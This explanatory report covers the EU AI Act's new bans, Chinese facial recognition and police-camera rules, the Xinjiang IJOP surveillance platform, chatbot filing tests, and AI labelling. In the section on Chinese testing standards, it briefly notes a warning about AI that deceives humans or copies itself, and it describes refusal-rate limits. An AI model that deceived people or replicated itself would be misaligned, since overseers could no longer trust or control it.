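EDRi and its partners accept that the harms are severe but argue that lawmakers rushed the bans through an unsuitable process. The Digital Omnibus was meant to simplify the AI Act, and Article 112 already provided for an annual review of the prohibited practices. The groups also say the Commission did not produce a robust impact assessment or hold a proper public consultation on the Omnibus.

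The timing supports part of this criticism. In May 2025, most member states at a meeting about the review saw no need to amend Article 5, yet the Council proposed these bans ten months later. The Commission published its review on 20 May 2026, 13 days after the negotiators had reached a deal, so lawmakers agreed on the wording before they had the official analysis of the gap.

However, the annual review can only lead to a proposal for a new ban, which becomes law only if Parliament and the Council adopt it, as they did with the Omnibus. The Commission reached the same conclusion about the gap using incidents from before the Grok scandal. A slower process might have improved the wording, but it would have left nudification apps outside Article 5 for longer.

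The groups fear that the wording will lead providers to block lawful material, such as consensual adult content and information about sexual health, to avoid the Act's highest fines. The exceptions for consent and for non-realistic images protect some of this material, and "reasonable" safeguards are a lower standard than preventing every misuse. But a provider may find it cheaper to block all nudity than to verify consent, especially since the provider of an image generator normally has no contact with the person in a photograph.

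Safety testing is another weak point. Where national law provides a defence, the recitals allow testers to check whether a system produces child sexual abuse material, but they contain no similar exception for testing whether a released system makes nude images of adults without consent. Testers could avoid this problem by using pictures of people who have agreed to take part, but an explicit exception would have been clearer.

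## Facial recognition and police surveillance in China

China has no equivalent of the EU's ban on live facial recognition by police. Its rules on the technology mainly protect people from businesses and landlords that demand face scans, and the police keep wide discretion. The most specific rules are in the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* ("the 2025 Measures"), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with the national police ministry. They have been in force since 1 June 2025.

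### What the 2025 Measures require

The Measures cover both one-to-one checks, such as opening a door with one's face, and one-to-many searches for a particular person. Anyone who uses the technology needs "a specific purpose and sufficient necessity" and must choose the method that affects people least. An organisation must assess the risks in advance and keep the assessment for at least three years. It must also tell people who is processing their faces, why, and for how long.

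An organisation that relies on consent for face scans must ask for it separately, rather than within its general terms. People can withdraw their consent, and parents decide for children under 14. Chinese law also recognises grounds other than consent, so not every face scan requires it.

Article 10 bars organisations from making facial recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would serve the same purpose, and requires them to offer a convenient alternative to anyone who refuses a scan. A gym that admits members by face scan, for example, would also have to accept a card or a code.

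This rule followed public anger at Shanghai hotels that had demanded face scans from guests, according to China Development Brief's *Security Management Measures Concerning the Application of Facial Recognition Technology*. China Development Brief also says the Measures prohibit compulsory scans at hotels and gated communities. This slightly overstates the ban, because any other national rule on identity checks overrides Article 10. If such a rule required hotels to scan faces, guests could not rely on the Measures to refuse.

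Facial data must stay on the device that collected them, and the organisation may not send them over the internet, unless the person gives separate consent or another law allows it. This makes large leaks less likely, since a chain of shops cannot by default gather its customers' faces on a central server.

An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must file details with the provincial cyberspace authority within 30 working days, but it does not need a licence. Because the threshold applies only to stored faces, a system that deleted each face after comparing it could scan millions of people without reaching the threshold.

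The Measures allow facial recognition equipment in public places only where it is needed for public security, and whoever installs it must limit the area it covers and put up clear signs. A shopping centre therefore may not use it to recognise its best customers. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act does not cover such commercial uses, although European data protection law also restricts them. The Measures forbid anyone to install the equipment in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms or toilets.

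The Measures do not apply to research and development or to training algorithms. The introduction to the English translation, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this a loophole for "apparently unrestricted use". The use is probably more restricted than this suggests, because the Personal Information Protection Law still treats faces as sensitive data, but developers are exempt from the Measures' rules on local storage and filing.

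The CAC's 2023 draft prohibited using facial recognition to analyse people's ethnicity or religion, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Firms using facial recognition in China face new rules with some exceptions* (2023). This would have been the closest Chinese counterpart to the EU's ban on biometric sorting by race or belief, but the final text contains nothing similar. Gong and Luo (2025), in *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?*, describe the deleted clauses as "detail-oriented" and think the changes reflect a wish to regulate the technology without stifling it. "Detail-oriented" does not fit a ban on ethnic analysis, which restricts the purposes for which the technology may be used.

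### A lawsuit against a safari park

Chinese courts dealt with compulsory face scans before the Measures existed. In April 2019, the law professor Guo Bing and his wife bought annual passes to Hangzhou Safari Park, which took their fingerprints and photographs. That October, the park replaced fingerprint entry with facial recognition and asked pass holders to register their faces. China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021) reports that Guo refused and sued.

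The park soon began letting visitors choose between fingerprints and face scans, according to China Daily's *Park alters entry rules following facial recognition tech lawsuit* (2019). Guo still continued with the case.

In November 2020, a district court ordered the park to delete Guo's photograph. The court accepted that a park may collect biometric data to speed up entry, but Guo had agreed only to fingerprints when he bought the pass. It also awarded him 1,038 yuan (about $158) for breach of contract. *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case* (Ma, 2021) reports that the appeal court upheld this award in April 2021. The appeal court also ordered the park to delete Guo's fingerprints, finding that it had no reason to keep them because it had stopped using fingerprint entry.

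According to the online magazine Sixth Tone, Guo hoped to set a precedent against businesses that require face scans for entry, but the judges limited their ruling to his contract with the park. Shen (2021), in *China’s first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling*, notes that the appeal court did not examine whether the park could keep turning away customers who refused to provide facial data.

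Later rules largely filled this gap. Gong and Luo explain that a 2021 Supreme People's Court opinion on facial recognition requires courts to support residents who ask a building manager for another way to enter their homes. Article 10 of the Measures extended this principle to identity checks in general.

Guo could win because a company needed his consent and did not have it. Someone who objected to police facial recognition could not use the same argument, since state organs often do not need consent.

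### What the police may do

The entry for *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies the Measures as applying mainly to the private sector. The Measures do not exempt the police by name, but their rules on notice, local storage and alternatives to face scans can all be overridden by other laws, and their consent rule applies only to those who rely on consent. They also require equipment in public places to serve public security, which restricts the police less than a shop because the police can claim that almost any camera they install serves that purpose.

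One article may even increase the state's role, because it encourages organisations to check identities through the national population database and a state online identity service. If companies do this, fewer of them will hold copies of people's faces, but the state may obtain more records of where people prove who they are.

The State Council's *Regulation on the Management of Public Security Video Image Information Systems* (2025), in force since 1 April 2025, is the main text on video cameras and ranks above the Measures. Local governments build the camera systems on main roads, bridges and squares. The operators of places such as shopping centres, schools, hospitals and stations build their own, and government departments guide where the key cameras go. Nobody else may install cameras in these places.

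The regulation contains privacy protections. Operators must put up signs and record who retrieves footage and why. They may not film inside hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets or changing rooms. To protect their life, health or property, a person can ask to see footage that concerns them, although the operator has to agree. Anyone who publishes footage that could harm people must protect details such as faces and number plates.

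Other provisions mainly help the police. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days, then delete it once it has served its purpose. Privacy rules usually set a maximum storage period, but this minimum ensures that footage remains available to investigators. Operators must also register each system with the local police within 30 days of starting it, giving its location and the number and type of cameras.

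State organs may retrieve footage for law enforcement, emergencies and other legal duties. They must follow the procedures in other laws and take no more than their duties require, but the regulation itself does not require a court order. Penalties for private offenders under the regulation are low. Zhang (2025), in *China; Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information*, puts the maximum fine at 20,000 yuan (about $2,760), though serious misuse of data can lead to heavier penalties under other laws.

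The regulation defines a video system as one that can collect, transmit, display and store images. This definition leaves out analysis, and the regulation has no rules on face matching. Neither the regulation nor the Measures specify when police may compare live video with a watchlist, whom they may put on the list or how long a search may last. The EU's ban consists mostly of such conditions.

### How large the camera networks are

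For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had awarded to facial recognition firms. The average prefecture, an administrative unit between province and county, bought 2,118 surveillance cameras per quarter, which works out at about 17 million across the whole sample in roughly six years. In a 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the province.

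Cameras are only one part of police surveillance. Every citizen has a national identity card, which they need for many public and private services, so the authorities can link a person's records from different sources to one identity number. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* explains that the police ministry began a project around 2000 to connect police databases across the country, and later adopted "intelligence-led policing", a model that British police pioneered in the 1990s. The ministry does not have to report its surveillance to any other agency or to the public.

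Official documents from 2025 and 2026 show that the state is making the camera networks easier to find, connect and analyse. In a notice titled *北京市公安局关于开展公共安全视频图像信息系统备案工作的公告*, the Beijing Public Security Bureau told operators to register existing systems by July 2025, on paper or through a national police website. This gives the police a register of cameras they do not own and may also help them find illegal ones.

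Two national standards took effect on 1 May 2026. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Public Security Video Image Information Sharing and Exchange Network Technical Requirements* (2025) covers the networks that carry shared footage within and between cities. The agency's *Video and image analysis system for public security* (2025), a recommended standard, sets general requirements for the software that analyses the footage. The standards suggest that officials expect shared footage and automated analysis to become routine, but they do not show how often police match faces.

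### The Xinjiang platform

The best-documented Chinese police system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The platform combines data about people and flags people for officials to investigate.

Human Rights Watch learned how the platform works from a mobile app that officials use to communicate with it. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they could not log in or see anyone's data. They reconstructed some of the app's screens, which a person familiar with the app recognised, and read the source code to identify other functions. The app's developer belonged to a state-owned military contractor, which did not answer the researchers' questions.

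Officials use the app to record details as specific as a person's height in centimetres and the colour of their car. The platform links these details to the person's identity number and also tracks phones, identity cards, vehicles, electricity use and visits to petrol stations. The table gives examples of what the platform flags or the app prompts officials to treat as suspicious.

| Area | Example |
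|---|---|
| Phones | Using a phone registered to someone else |
| Electricity | Using more than a "normal" amount |
| Movement | Leaving one's registered area without police permission |
| Family | Having a relative with a new phone number or foreign links |
| Software | Using any of 51 listed tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs |
| Religion | Donating to a mosque or preaching the Quran without authorisation |
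| Daily life | Avoiding the neighbours and rarely using the front door |

If a household's electricity use rises sharply, the platform alerts officials, and one of them is assigned to investigate. The official may visit, question the family, check their phones and report back through the app, which also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks. If the explanation is harmless, such as a new heater, the investigation may end there.

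The authorities detain some of the people the platform flags, in prisons or "political education" camps, and put others under house arrest or forbid them to leave their area or the country. Checkpoints enforce these limits by reading identity cards, recognising faces and collecting identifying data from phones. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to one million people, though the platform did not necessarily select all of them.

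The Chinese government says it needs such surveillance to fight separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered deadly violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi. In a March 2019 policy paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Officials claim their systems target terrorists "with precision".

The app gives this account limited support. It prompts officials to look for violent videos and for the families of people who blew themselves up, but most of what it treats as suspicious has no clear connection with terrorism. Terrorists are also rare, while many people use extra electricity or borrow a phone, so such criteria are imprecise and nearly everyone flagged for them will be innocent. Human Rights Watch concludes that fighting genuine terrorism is not a central aim of the platform, and that many or perhaps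 all of the practices it describes also seem to violate Chinese law.

The app shows what officials were ordered to do, but not how many alerts they received or what share led to detention. Human Rights Watch examined a version from November 2017, which cannot show how the platform works now. The organisation found that the platform's basic design resembled systems that police were planning or introducing elsewhere in China, although Xinjiang's was more intrusive.

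If a European police force ran the platform, the ban on live facial recognition would cover only a small part of it. Most of the platform's data do not come from faces, and a person who steps up to a checkpoint scanner arguably takes an active part in the check. The ban on social scoring would fit better, since the platform judges people by their social behaviour and the police then restrict their movements for reasons such as their electricity use. The ban on predicting crime from profiles might also apply.

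Both bans apply only to AI systems. The contractor announced in 2016 that it would build a program to predict terrorism from unusual behaviour, which sounds like AI, but some of the known alerts could come from simple rules that people wrote. A European government that used such a platform might also claim the national security exemption, but the claim would probably fail because the platform also monitors ordinary conduct.

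### Protests and police purchases

Xinjiang is an extreme case, but police elsewhere in China also seem to buy facial recognition for political reasons. Beraja and colleagues tested whether local police buy more of it after unrest and whether the technology reduces later unrest. They combined the contracts with 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports.

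To test whether unrest led police to buy more facial recognition technology, the researchers compared each prefecture with itself over time and accounted for nationwide changes. Roughly 18 additional events of unrest (one standard deviation) led to about 0.7 additional police contracts for facial recognition in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Most of the increase came after the unrest rather than before it. Police also bought more cameras.

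Something else, such as a local economic crisis, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists also estimated the effect using only unrest that they could predict from local weather on days when protests took place elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm may keep people at home, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software. This method produced a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The exact figure depends on how a computer randomly splits the data, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. The link looks solid, but the simpler estimate of about 0.2 is a better guide to its size.

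It is harder to measure whether facial recognition reduces unrest, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead examined how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places that had already bought different amounts of the technology. An increase of one standard deviation in police facial recognition weakened the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought cameras, though cameras alone made no clear difference.

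The economists also found that facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not significantly reduce unrest. This supports their interpretation, because it means the result probably does not just reflect more modern local government.

The evidence that facial recognition suppresses protest is weaker than the evidence that protest leads to purchases. Nobody assigned the technology to prefectures at random, and police who bought it may have become stricter in other ways at the same time. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the result is significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. The data also come from news reports in a country with censorship, although the economists found similar results for more and less politically sensitive events. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

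Even if the technology did reduce protests, it would still be unclear how. Police might have identified and detained organisers, or people might have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them. EU lawmakers feared that live identification would have this second effect. The study offers some of the best quantitative evidence for this concern, although Chinese protesters face greater risks than most European ones.

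Beraja and colleagues also found that political demand helped the industry. Firms that won their first police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, and many of them were for commercial customers. These firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another public body. They found no damage to competing facial recognition firms, but did not examine whether the spending drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

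### Comparing the rules with Article 5(1)(h)

The table compares the main provisions of the EU ban with the two Chinese texts.

| | EU ban | 2025 Measures | Video regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Police and those acting for them | Organisations and individuals using facial recognition, but mainly companies in practice | Operators of public cameras, and state organs that retrieve footage |
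| Sufficient purpose | Finding certain victims or missing people, preventing serious threats, finding suspects of listed crimes | Public security, for equipment in public places | Public security for cameras, any legal duty for state access to footage |
| Who authorises | A court or independent authority, for each search | Nobody; filing after 100,000 stored faces | Nobody independent; registration with the police |
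| Who can complain | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Any organisation or individual | Any organisation or individual |
| Who handles complaints | A data protection authority or similarly independent body | Departments responsible for protecting personal information | The police, or a higher authority if officials are at fault |

As the first row shows, China can have both strict rules on facial recognition and extensive police surveillance because the Measures give people their clearest rights against companies. The EU ban, by contrast, applies to the police.

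The EU and Chinese rules differ most in the purposes they accept. For example, the European Commission considers it illegal for police to scan all festival visitors for anyone wanted for drug trafficking. Under the Chinese texts, catching wanted criminals is clearly a public security purpose, and neither text requires the police to name a target. Police could use the same reasoning to look for people who had organised a peaceful protest, if the authorities regarded the protest as a threat to public order.

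For authorisation, the Chinese rules rely on paperwork filed with the authorities after a system has started. The police can learn from registration where cameras are, but it does not require anyone outside the police to decide whether a particular search is justified. The prosecutors who may approve searches in Sweden are not clearly independent either, but they at least have to consider each request.

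On paper, the right to complain is similar in China and the EU. Under the Measures, the authority that receives a complaint must deal with it promptly and report the outcome, and the video regulation expressly allows anyone to report police misconduct. But the Chinese authorities that respond are less independent. The police are among the authorities that supervise facial recognition, and their own superiors can order corrections and discipline officers who misuse video.

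Independent regulators do not guarantee a result either, as the Commission's inaction over Hungary showed. But in Hungary civil society groups could publish their analysis, lawyers could take the police to court, and voters replaced the government. Human Rights Watch argues that China has no independent judiciary or free press and is hostile to independent civil society groups, so people there have no comparable way to hold the government to account. Protesters in China therefore have little chance of stopping the police from scanning their faces, although customers can refuse a company's face scan with some confidence.

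## How China steers AI through registration, content rules and industrial plans

China's rules on chatbots, like those on facial recognition, restrict companies more than the state. A company needs official approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public, and officials check how the chatbot answers questions on politics and other subjects. A ministry that uses the same model only internally does not need this approval. Officials also steer the AI industry through subsidies and plans, and they use AI themselves to run services, manage cities and watch for threats to public order.

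### What a company must do before launch

Since March 2022, Chinese companies have had to file details of some recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos a user sees. In 2023, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* extended this requirement to chatbots. The requirement covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public.

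The rules leave out much of the procedure. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced it together from policy documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, adds detail on the tests. A company with its own model goes through roughly these steps:

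1. It files basic information about its algorithm with the CAC, China's internet regulator. Lawyers described this step as largely a formality.
2. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
3. It carries out a security assessment, which includes testing the model with its own bank of questions.
4. It submits the assessment to the authorities, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
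5. It gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts, so that officials or outside testers can question the model. If they are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again.
6. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch the chatbot. It must display the model's name and filing number, and label what the chatbot generates.

A company that only connects its app to another firm's filed model can register with the local cyberspace office instead. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier document by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, required companies building on another firm's foundation model to choose one already on file. This rules out any foreign model whose developer has not filed it.

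Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many firms only have to register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who says officials treated registration like a licence by withholding acceptance until the model satisfied them. For public chatbots, the evidence supports Sheehan's view. A company cannot formally fail, but it can spend a long time revising its model. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up.

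By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or functions that use a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported totals of 988 and 598 four months earlier. Filings grew by 26% over that period, while registrations, the shorter route, grew by 60%.

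These totals do not show how many versions of each model officials have checked. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025, found that the registry mostly lists model families. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, for example, share one entry. Qian puts the usual wait for a newly developed model at two to five months, and developers might release several updates in that time. The national standard requires companies to reassess a model themselves after an important update, and Bit Wise reports that the CAC stays in contact with them after launch.

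### What the tests look for

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company's question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
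| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, defamation, using someone's likeness | 20 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors in medical or financial information | 20 |

The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random for a test checked by people and at least 1,000 for a test checked by software. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Both tests use the model's raw output, so users should see fewer bad answers once the company's filters remove some.

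A model can average 90% and still have serious gaps. If only 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 covered separatism, a model could answer all 50 badly and lose just 2.5 percentage points. Officials who tested the model themselves would probably notice, which is one reason their own questioning may matter more than the company's report.

Another test requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes, as well as topics such as gender and health, so a developer cannot pass by making the chatbot avoid politics altogether. Because the chatbot has to discuss the political system in terms the authorities accept, the tests influence what users learn as well as what they cannot read.

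The standard is recommended rather than mandatory. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Companies still have a reason to follow it because, according to its introduction, it supports filing and testing. The organisations that drafted it include Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry.

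Chinese and European aims partly overlap. A tool for making nude images of real people would conflict with both China's rules on pornography and likeness and the EU's new ban on such systems. The Chinese standard also requires consent for personal information in training data. But Article 5 of the AI Act has no equivalent of China's political tests, so a chatbot that ridiculed a European government would not breach it.

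China's filing rules would not stop a city from scoring its residents, because they cover services that generate content for the public. A scoring system evaluates people and may never be open to the public. The filing rules protect the state from what a chatbot might tell citizens but, unlike the EU's bans, do not protect citizens from how the state might use AI.

Chinese standard-setters have also considered more distant dangers. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological weapons. The 31 risks in the 2025 standard don't specifically include these dangers, so a company could pass the content tests without checking for them.

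### Labels on generated material

Since 1 September 2025, the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have required two labels. One is visible or audible, such as a notice on an image or a spoken announcement in a recording. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and names the service that produced the content. The EU's duty to label deepfakes began to apply eleven months later.

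China also gives social media platforms a large role in labelling AI content. When someone uploads an AI-made video, the platform checks for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the video, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI content. In each case, the platform adds its own name or code to the metadata.

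Companies seem to have responded quickly. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, the video app Douyin and others introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. Text copied from Zhipu AI's Qingyan chatbot now includes a disclaimer.

The Measures forbid anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels. However, a user may ask a provider for content without a visible label if the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling it. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception suits film studios and advertisers, but dishonest users can also use it to obtain content with no visible label. The logs may help investigators trace those users, but the risk of being traced may also make people more cautious about producing political satire.

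### AI Plus and the role of local governments

The State Council (2025) launched AI Plus, its main programme for spreading AI, in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* describes the programme as a continuation of China's 2017 plan to become a global AI leader by 2030.

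The best-known targets cover "smart terminal devices", such as AI phones and connected cars, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. Their adoption rate is supposed to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The document does not specify whether this means a share of people, companies or devices sold, so an official could report success if most new phones included an AI assistant that few people used.

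The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, oversees AI Plus, and ministries write plans for their own sectors. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, one of these plans, which CSET translated, mentions choosing 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Regional governments adapt the programme to local conditions, and the State Council wants officials to copy what works elsewhere.

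Local governments have also paid for AI directly, some since before AI Plus. Qian found that dozens of cities offered one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each model filed. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Companies may also receive vouchers for computing power. These subsidies turn a safety procedure into a measure of economic success, because each new filing helps a city look innovative.

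For public administration, AI Plus envisages services that identify what people need before they apply, and AI that handles paperwork from start to finish. It also calls for AI in disaster prevention, public tenders, policing and "public security early warning". The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles could apply to a similar warning system in Europe, depending on what the warnings were based on, which the document does not specify.

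Hangzhou's City Brain, which predates AI Plus, is a good example of AI in city government. The city and Hangzhou-based Alibaba began building it in 2016. The system combines footage from traffic cameras with other data, detects jams and accidents, and adjusts the timing of traffic lights. It affects even drivers who never use an AI product themselves. The police can retrieve footage from public cameras, so a network built for traffic may also help them.

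### Whether the coordination works

The evidence on AI Plus is still limited. Alibaba reported that traffic in one trial district of Hangzhou moved 15% faster with City Brain. This is the company's own before-and-after figure, and other changes to roads or public transport could explain part of it. Even if the figure is accurate, a gain in traffic control does not show that AI improves other public services.

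Qian's registry data, which are broader but less direct, show that private companies dominated both the development and the deployment of models, while state bodies mostly used AI for narrow tasks. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had deployed seven customer service assistants. An information centre run by the Guangxi regional government had built a model to help with legal coordination between China and South-East Asian countries. Only three entries resembled AI agents. Qian concludes that, up to 2025, state bodies were "scratching the surface" of the uses envisaged in AI Plus.

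This conclusion may be too pessimistic about the state's own use of AI, because the registry leaves out systems that officials use internally. The data also end three months after the programme began. The data are more useful for judging the subsidies. Five provincial-level regions, those whose cities could afford the largest rewards, accounted for over 80% of models developed and deployed. Qian suspects that some companies filed models mainly to collect this money, and warns of waste at a time when many local governments are short of funds.

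The available figures show that companies are filing many models and that local officials want more of them, but not whether AI has made government cheaper or fairer, or whether companies would have built most of these products without subsidies.

### Legal changes in 2025 and 2026

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment added the law's first article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article creates few precise duties, but the amendment also raised the maximum fines under the law to 10 million yuan. The higher fines matter for chatbots because the generative AI rules rely partly on the Cybersecurity Law for their penalties.

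China still has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The government also plans faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Wang gave no date for any of these laws. Scholars at Zhejiang University published a proposal for an AI law in October.

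On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would add 14 to the list of prohibited exports and 26 to the list requiring a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government affairs.

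The controls would also cover a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad. They would not cover foreign customers who use the model through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In that case the model can stay on servers in China, and customers receive only its answers. The controls would therefore do more to protect the technology than to limit what foreigners can do with it.

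The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Chan (2026) points to official concerns about national security and the "misuse and abuse" of technology in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. These explanations are compatible, since a government can routinely update a list it keeps for security reasons. Neither explanation concerns the human rights of people abroad, and the EU's ban on live facial recognition does not restrict exports.

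### The principles China has endorsed

In November 2021, China and the other members of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, under which AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Brussee mentioned this pledge in connection with the social credit system. Its wording on social scoring is stricter than that of Article 5(1)(c), which applies only if the score leads to unjustified or out-of-context treatment.

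However, the recommendation is not binding, so no regulator can fine a government for ignoring it, and it defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance. China can argue that its points schemes mostly use fixed rules rather than AI. The part on mass surveillance is harder to reconcile with the police platform in Xinjiang.

China has continued to promote international rules. In AI Plus, it describes AI as a public good that should benefit all countries and supports the UN as the main forum for governing it. On 6 November 2026, Chinese lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). These commitments are in some tension with the export controls proposed three weeks earlier. Officials and experts quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline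 tech exports* (2026) maintain that China can protect core technologies and remain open. The exemption for access through programming interfaces partly supports that claim.

### The case for coordination and the objections

Two Chinese legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University, defend China's approach of making AI rules for particular sectors before a general law. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), they argue that AI poses different risks in different industries, so sector rules can be more precise. The legislature can then learn what works from courts, local laws and pilot programmes before it passes a national statute. China could also draw on its experience regulating social media, online games and e-commerce.

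Europe's recent difficulties support part of this argument. The EU passed a general law, then had to postpone its high-risk duties and add new bans within two years. China introduced labelling of AI content earlier and can revise its test questions every month. But a general law can bind public authorities as well as companies, as the AI Act does. Zhi and Dai do not address this advantage in the excerpts.

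The scholars acknowledge that China's rules on algorithm registration and security assessments need more authority, and they want China to move them into higher-ranking legislation. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 complained that procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing, so companies could learn little from each other's experience. The CAC was also struggling with the number of filings. Moving quickly helps the regulator, but a company that cannot predict how it will be assessed may delay its product or sell only to other businesses.

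Qian objects that there is less coordination than either admirers or critics assume. Cities compete for the same companies, developers pursue different strategies, and the central government does not decide who builds what. Officials might reply that AI Plus was never meant to control every project, since regions are told to adapt the programme and failed experiments are tolerated. That is a reasonable defence of local variety, but it does not justify paying companies for filings of little use.

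The most serious objection to the testing procedure is that it lets the authorities decide which account of Chinese politics a chatbot may give, without publishing a list of the questions they ask. A company that disagrees has little choice but to retrain its model, and users cannot know how the chatbot would otherwise have answered. Supporters can argue that every country restricts some content and that users benefit from tests for discrimination, privacy violations and dangerous errors.

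A general AI law could make these procedures clearer and set limits on the state's own use of AI. The outline Wang gave in November covered data, computing power, algorithms, safety standards and ethics. As Caixin reported it, the outline mentioned no limits on the police or other public authorities.

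## The dispute over what strict regulation costs Europe

Critics of the AI Act say strict rules are one reason Europe lags behind the United States and China in AI. In July 2026 the EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the Act's most demanding duties but added to its list of bans. The critics argue that the bans keep useful products off the market, that the duties for high-risk systems cost too much, and that uncertainty about the law deters investment. The claim about the bans has the least evidence.

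### Who pressed for the Digital Omnibus

The campaign for simpler rules gained force in September 2024 with *The future of European competitiveness*, a report that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. Draghi argued that Europe innovated too little, paid too much for energy and had too many rules, including around 100 laws on technology.

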